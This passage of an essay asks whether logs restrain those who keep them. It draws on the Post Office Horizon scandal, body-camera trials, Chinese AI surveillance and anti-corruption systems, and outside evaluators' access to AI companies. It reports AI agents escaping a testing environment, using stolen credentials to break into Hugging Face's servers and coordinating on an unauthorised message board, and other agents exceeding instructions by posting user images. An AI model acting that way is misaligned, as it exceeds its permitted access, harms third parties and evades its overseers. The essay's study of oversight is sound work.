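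The opinions also encourage the government to use agents itself, and suggest them for administrative approvals, court work, recognising abnormal behaviour and guiding public opinion. A verifiable log of such an agent could contain evidence of official abuse, but the opinions don't specify who outside the government could read it.

### The same six months in China and the EU

China's labelling measures and the EU's AI Act both require some logs to be kept for at least six months. The Chinese logs identify who received unlabelled content, while the European logs, once the duty applies, will record how a high-risk system ran. Their effects on people differ even more than their purposes, because of the institutions around them.

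| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | A provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| Minimum period | Six months | Six months |
| Courts | The Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts | Judges can block access to records and strike down laws on keeping them |
| Press | No free press to investigate how officials use the log | Journalists can publish evidence of misuse |
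| Regulators | The internet regulator also enforces censorship, and the police ministry answers only to the party | The law requires data-protection authorities to be independent of the government |

Suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI service to draw a cartoon of the mayor, and the mayor's office asks the police to find out who made it. In China, the provider would have the shopkeeper's details and little chance of defending a refusal to hand them over. According to Human Rights Watch, the police ministry does not have to make its surveillance activities public or report them to any other government agency. The shopkeeper might therefore never learn how the police traced the cartoon.

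A European provider could hold similar details in its ordinary account records, whatever the AI Act requires. The police would need a legal basis to demand them, and mocking a mayor is normally lawful. The provider could challenge the demand, the shopkeeper could complain to the data-protection authority, and a newspaper could print both the story and the cartoon. But the provider may prefer to cooperate quietly, and a shopkeeper who never hears about the request can't contest it.

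Xu gives an example of the difference these institutions can make. After the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed secret US surveillance in 2013, the press reported it widely, and in 2015 Congress restricted the government's collection of phone records. Many authoritarian governments were expanding their surveillance over the same period. Congress acted only after a leak, and a leak can't have that effect where newspapers can't print it and legislators can't act on it.

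### What carries over to reasoning traces

On Xu's theory, records of conversations with AI would be more valuable to a dictator than camera footage because they contain information people normally hide. A chat can show that someone was frightened, undecided or angry about a refused benefit weeks before a camera could record them at a protest. A reasoning trace could add the model's guess about the person's loyalties.

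Such guesses are often wrong, but a government without independent courts has less reason to care. If it wants to prevent protests, it may be willing to detain several harmless people to catch one organiser. The system in Xinjiang flagged people for their electricity use, which suggests that weak evidence does not deter such a government.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The prompts alone reveal much of what the traces do. People who know that the state can read their chats will be careful about what they type, and Xu acknowledges that surveillance may eventually make citizens even better at hiding their views. People can't as easily hide their faces from police facial recognition.

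Researchers could test this much as Xu tested the Golden Shield Project. Local police forces have announced at different times that they adopted DeepSeek, so a study could compare the change in political arrests after a force adopted it with the change over the same period in places that had not yet done so. The study would need evidence that each force used the model, since an announcement may be only publicity. It would also need to separate the effect of stored reasoning from that of better data analysis, which would be hard without access to police files.

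The evidence is already enough to conclude that dividing access among five key holders, as proposed, would protect nobody under such a government if one party controlled the office, the tribunal and the regulator. That party would have the three shares it needs to read the records, even with the encryption working as designed. Stronger protections are to record less, delete sooner and let people run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider holds a log.

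Countries with independent courts also have reason to consider those protections, because a later government can inherit their records. In Venezuela, several million voters signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. In 2004 Chávez's government obtained their names and distributed them to officials in a searchable program. Xu cites research which found that, after the list's release, earnings fell by 5% and employment fell by 1.3 percentage points among the voters it identified as opponents.

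## Whether records restrain those who keep them

Records have sometimes restrained the organisations that keep them, but usually only after outsiders gained the power to force their release. It took most of two decades for British courts to overturn dozens of convictions with the help of documents that the Post Office had withheld from the people it prosecuted. Body cameras did not measurably change police conduct in Washington, DC. A Chinese system that caught thousands of corrupt officials ran in only 30 counties and cities. AI companies have begun to show their records to outside evaluators, but they still largely decide what the public sees.

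### The Post Office and its error logs

In 2000 the British Post Office began using an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran these branches, often from their own shops. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the sub-postmaster had to pay the difference. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes what happened when Horizon's figures were wrong.

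Sub-postmasters had no way to dispute a figure within the system. They could phone a helpline, but the Post Office treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt and at most gave them time to pay. Some paid with savings or loans. Others falsified their accounts to hide a shortfall they could not explain or afford to repay. The Post Office then prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It brought these cases itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided what evidence to give the defence.

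Fujitsu, the computer company that ran Horizon, held two kinds of record that could have helped the defence: audit data showing every key pressed in a branch, and error logs in which Fujitsu's staff described faults in the system. The Post Office had a contractual right to both. But getting the audit data took time and money, so in disputes the Post Office relied on management reports that a High Court judge later called "confusing, contradictory". The Court of Appeal knew of no case before the High Court litigation in which the Post Office had disclosed an error log.

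Some of the accused did ask for the audit data. Asking for the error logs was harder because a defendant first had to know they existed. Chappidi and colleagues would call the audit data a record from the system and the error logs records about it. Similarly, a refused housing applicant might think to ask for the agent's trace of their own claim, but not for the provider's internal list of cases where the model misread bank statements.

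People at both Fujitsu and the Post Office had seen signs of trouble early. A Fujitsu error report from April 2001 noted that engineers visiting a branch had seen "phantom" sales appear. Fujitsu still blamed branch staff. In 2010, people from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug affecting about 40 branches. A note for the meeting warned that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" for other discrepancies.

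That same year, a senior Post Office manager considered whether to commission an independent review. The manager warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if people thought it doubted its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office did not appoint independent reviewers until 2012. The duty to disclose had become a reason not to create a record, which is a problem for optimists who rely on disclosure rules. An agency that had to give its AI agent's reasoning to tribunals could respond similarly by choosing a model that writes down less of it.

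Outside pressure eventually worked. *Computer Weekly* reported on the problems in 2009, and members of parliament passed on complaints from their constituents. About 580 sub-postmasters later sued together in the High Court. In 2019 the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". Fujitsu could also add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without telling the sub-postmaster, and an added transaction looked as if the sub-postmaster had entered it.

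The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, used these findings to refer 42 convictions to the Court of Appeal. The court quashed 39 of them in April 2021. The CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* reports that the judges found the failures of investigation and disclosure so serious that prosecuting any of the Horizon cases was "an affront to the conscience of the court". Three of the 42 people had died before the ruling. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more convictions.

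For the appeals, the Post Office's new legal team reviewed millions of documents and disclosed important ones that the Post Office had not produced even in the earlier High Court case.

Horizon also shows a limit of tamper-evident logs. They could have exposed Fujitsu's later edits to the accounts, but they would have preserved a phantom sale just as they would a real one, because Horizon had recorded it as a sale. If the benefits agent misread a €90 deposit as €900, its trace would contain the wrong figure followed by sensible reasoning. The applicant would need the bank's record to show the mistake, and the provider's fault reports to show that it was not a one-off.

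### Cameras on police officers

Supporters of body cameras hoped that police officers would behave better if they knew they were being recorded. Yokum and colleagues (2019) tested this with 2,224 officers of the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. Cameras were assigned at random, so the officers with and without them should have been alike in other ways.

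The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on how often officers used force and how often civilians complained about officers. The researchers also found no significant effect on other police activity or court outcomes, and suggested that people should expect less of the cameras.

With so many officers, the trial would probably have detected a large effect, but it could have missed a modest one, partly because officers without cameras sometimes work alongside officers who have them. If the officers without cameras also behaved better in front of a colleague's camera, the difference between the groups would understate the cameras' effect. Officers in a city full of phones may also have already expected someone to film them.

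The trial compared officers with cameras to officers without them. It did not compare footage that a police department may withhold with footage it must release, so we can't learn from it whether better access rules would have changed the result. That matters because police departments normally store their own officers' footage, and a person with a complaint has to ask the department or a court for a copy.

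The trial is still the best evidence here that recording people is not enough to restrain them. The restaurant software that reduced theft by servers had an advantage over cameras because it searched the records itself. Software could now search police footage too, but a police department that ran it would also decide what to do with the results.

### Zero Trust and its successors

China's government has tried to use records against its own officials. Its "Zero Trust" system cross-referenced large databases to look for signs of corruption in the working and personal lives of millions of government employees. Chen reported in 2019, in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, that it had helped catch 8,721 officials.

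It had done this while confined to 30 counties and cities, in a country with nearly 3,000 county-level areas. Chen described resistance from officials, and some local governments reportedly switched the system off. The obvious explanation is that the system would investigate the same people who had to accept it, but officials may also have had better reasons, such as concern about their families' privacy or false accusations. The figure of 8,721 does not show how many honest officials the system flagged.

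Newer anti-corruption systems have stronger support from senior leaders. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) describes plans by the Communist Party's discipline commission for data centres, platforms to supervise officials and shared software for handling cases. One academic Yang quotes wants the platforms to combine data from different departments on money flows, company ownership and family ties.

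Investigators have already reported some successes with such tools:

- In Suihua, in north-east China, discipline inspectors used a DeepSeek model to search records of old-age subsidies. They found payments to three people who had died, and behind them a network of corrupt officials and others. Stefanie Kam describes the case in a March 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.
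- In another case that Kam describes, DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify bribes routed through 20 shell companies. By hand, the work would have taken about three months.
- In Zhejiang Province, an AI system flagged several public tenders. Investigators found that an administrator of state assets, Feng Jiang, had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of the committees that reviewed the bids. A court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

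Feng's case comes from a documentary on state television, which has little reason to show the system's mistakes. But if the accounts are roughly right, people outside government benefited. A company that lost a contract because a rival had bribed the reviewers would want someone to search the tender records, and a local anti-corruption officer admitted that staff could not check every project themselves.

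Eight government agencies have since issued guidelines for using AI in public tendering. The agencies want systems with "human-like" reasoning that can flag irregular bids, supervise the review committees and make recommendations. Such a system could write out its reasons for suspecting a committee member. According to The Standard, the results should go to the authorities that enforce discipline and the law, but its report mentions no right for the suspected official to see them.

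These records restrain the people below whoever holds them. A county official has good reason to fear the discipline commission's software, but the commission answers to the party's leaders, who have no comparable outside body to fear. Kam notes that several former ministers faced accusations of political disloyalty as well as corruption, and warns that AI could centralise power as it speeds up investigations. Yang Weidong, a law professor also quoted in China Daily, thinks preventing the abuse of information is as important as fighting corruption, and calls for strict compliance with China's privacy law. A local official with no independent court to appeal to would have to rely on the commission to follow that advice.

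### What AI companies can expose about others

Providers can use their records to expose misconduct by their customers. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media. They had asked ChatGPT to help fix the tool's code and write sales material, which claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in the West to Chinese security services.

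OpenAI could find these accounts because the users sent their requests to its computers. This supports the optimists, because people who wanted to build a surveillance system left evidence with a company outside their government's control. But OpenAI decided whether to search, whom to ban and what to publish. It also had little to lose by exposing customers it didn't want, so this was a much easier test than exposing a government with which it had a large contract.

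Whether a provider could detect similar abuse in a government's classified work depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. If an intelligence agency uses the provider's ordinary service, the provider may be able to see its requests. If the agency runs the model on a secret network with no outside connection, the provider sees only what the agency sends back. If the model is open-weight, its developer may not know the agency uses it.

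On a classified government network, the AI provider could not act as a check. A log could still exist there, but someone independent with a security clearance, such as a judge or a member of a parliamentary intelligence committee, would need a right to read it. This is a serious gap in the argument that records restrain those who keep them, since classified work is where a government could most easily hide an improper order from the press and the courts.

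### What they disclose about themselves

A provider risks less by exposing customers than by exposing its own failures. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

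OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. The investigators were two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Outsiders examined the agents' reasoning as well as the damage, which is close to what optimists hope for, but they could do so because the company under investigation had invited them.

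Britain's parliament was less sure what it could demand. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether they were adequate and whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) noted in mid-October that new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. In one linked story, unsecured OpenAI agents posted 53 user images on the internet without the company's knowledge. Companies can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed, so a law requiring disclosure depends on someone reading the logs.

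### METR's redacted evidence

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders read its internal records. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. According to Сизов, six researchers have company laptops, office space and many of the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

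Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could read that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

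METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It drew on a large amount of private data, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff (METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change.

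METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything not already public, a much broader range than the categories it described in October. METR had been working on the study for some months, so an earlier agreement may have governed it.

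The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. Other experts might reasonably reach a different estimate from the same material, but they can't see what was redacted.

METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other people can ask about a gap that an evaluator discloses, so this is an improvement on Horizon, where defendants did not know what was missing.

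Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report and the missing information on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee either, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

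Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December but threatening no penalty. Byrne accepted a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that had to judge the risks. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. The danger of helping competitors is a good reason to keep the evidence out of a public report, and withholding it might even protect the public if that slows a race between companies. But the danger is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential reading, unless Anthropic believes the committee would leak the evidence. White does not claim this in the letter. Mowshowitz endorses a stronger measure for the United States, where Congress could subpoena such evidence.

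METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's earlier report, published in August, on the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a level of progress that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a sign of danger. An evaluator that depended on the company's goodwill might have kept quiet. METR made its disagreement public but had no power to order Anthropic to respond.

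### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as documents, because employees know which documents to ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni are the first two names on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on why reasoning traces can help people catch misbehaving models.

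The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

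The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

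Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may reasonably fire someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety. It could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone who was too helpful to an investigator. OpenAI holds most of the records that would help settle the question, such as the messages to METR and the findings of the internal investigation. METR has its side of the correspondence, but it may have promised to keep that confidential.

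Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings had already discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. This instruction is useful only if employees believe nobody will punish them for following it.

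The optimists worry that AI agents will replace the subordinates who might have exposed a superior's wrongdoing. At OpenAI, human subordinates spoke publicly only after they had lost their jobs.

### Three conditions

These cases suggest that a record is likely to restrain its keeper when the keeper can't withhold it and an independent body can read it and impose consequences.

| Case | The keeper could not withhold the record | An independent body could read it | That body could impose consequences | What followed |
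|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, original prosecutions | No | Courts saw only what the Post Office disclosed | Yes | Wrongful convictions |
| Horizon, later litigation and appeals | Mostly, once courts were overseeing disclosure | Yes | Yes | The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions |
| Body cameras in Washington, DC | The trial did not vary this | The trial did not vary this | The trial did not vary this | No measurable change in conduct |
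| Zero Trust | No, local governments could reportedly switch it off | No, its users answered to the party | Yes, against lower officials | 8,721 officials caught, but use stayed limited |
| OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident | No, OpenAI chose to share it | Yes, by invitation | No | METR published its findings |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | No, Anthropic gave access and chose the redactions | Yes, METR read it | No | Public conclusions, mostly hidden evidence |
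| Byrne's request to Anthropic | No | No | None threatened | A second request, due on 11 December |

Only the later Horizon litigation came close to meeting all three conditions, and it produced the clearest correction. The original prosecutions are the most useful comparison because they involved the same organisation and many of the same records. Those courts were independent and could have acquitted every defendant, but they did not have the error logs. METR, by contrast, has seen evidence that the public may never see, but its strongest sanction is to publish a critical report.

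The conditions probably matter together, so a law that supplied only one of them might achieve little. If legislators required AI companies to give evaluators every reasoning trace, the evaluators would still need a regulator or a court to act on what they found. A regulator with the power to impose large fines, under a law that let companies choose which traces to produce, could end up deciding cases without important records, as the original Horizon courts did.

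These cases do not prove the rule, because they were chosen rather than randomly sampled and none fully met all three conditions. Organisations that hid their records successfully never became scandals, so the true rate of failure may be higher than these cases suggest. It could instead be lower, because an official who drops an improper plan in case somebody reads the log leaves no scandal to find either.
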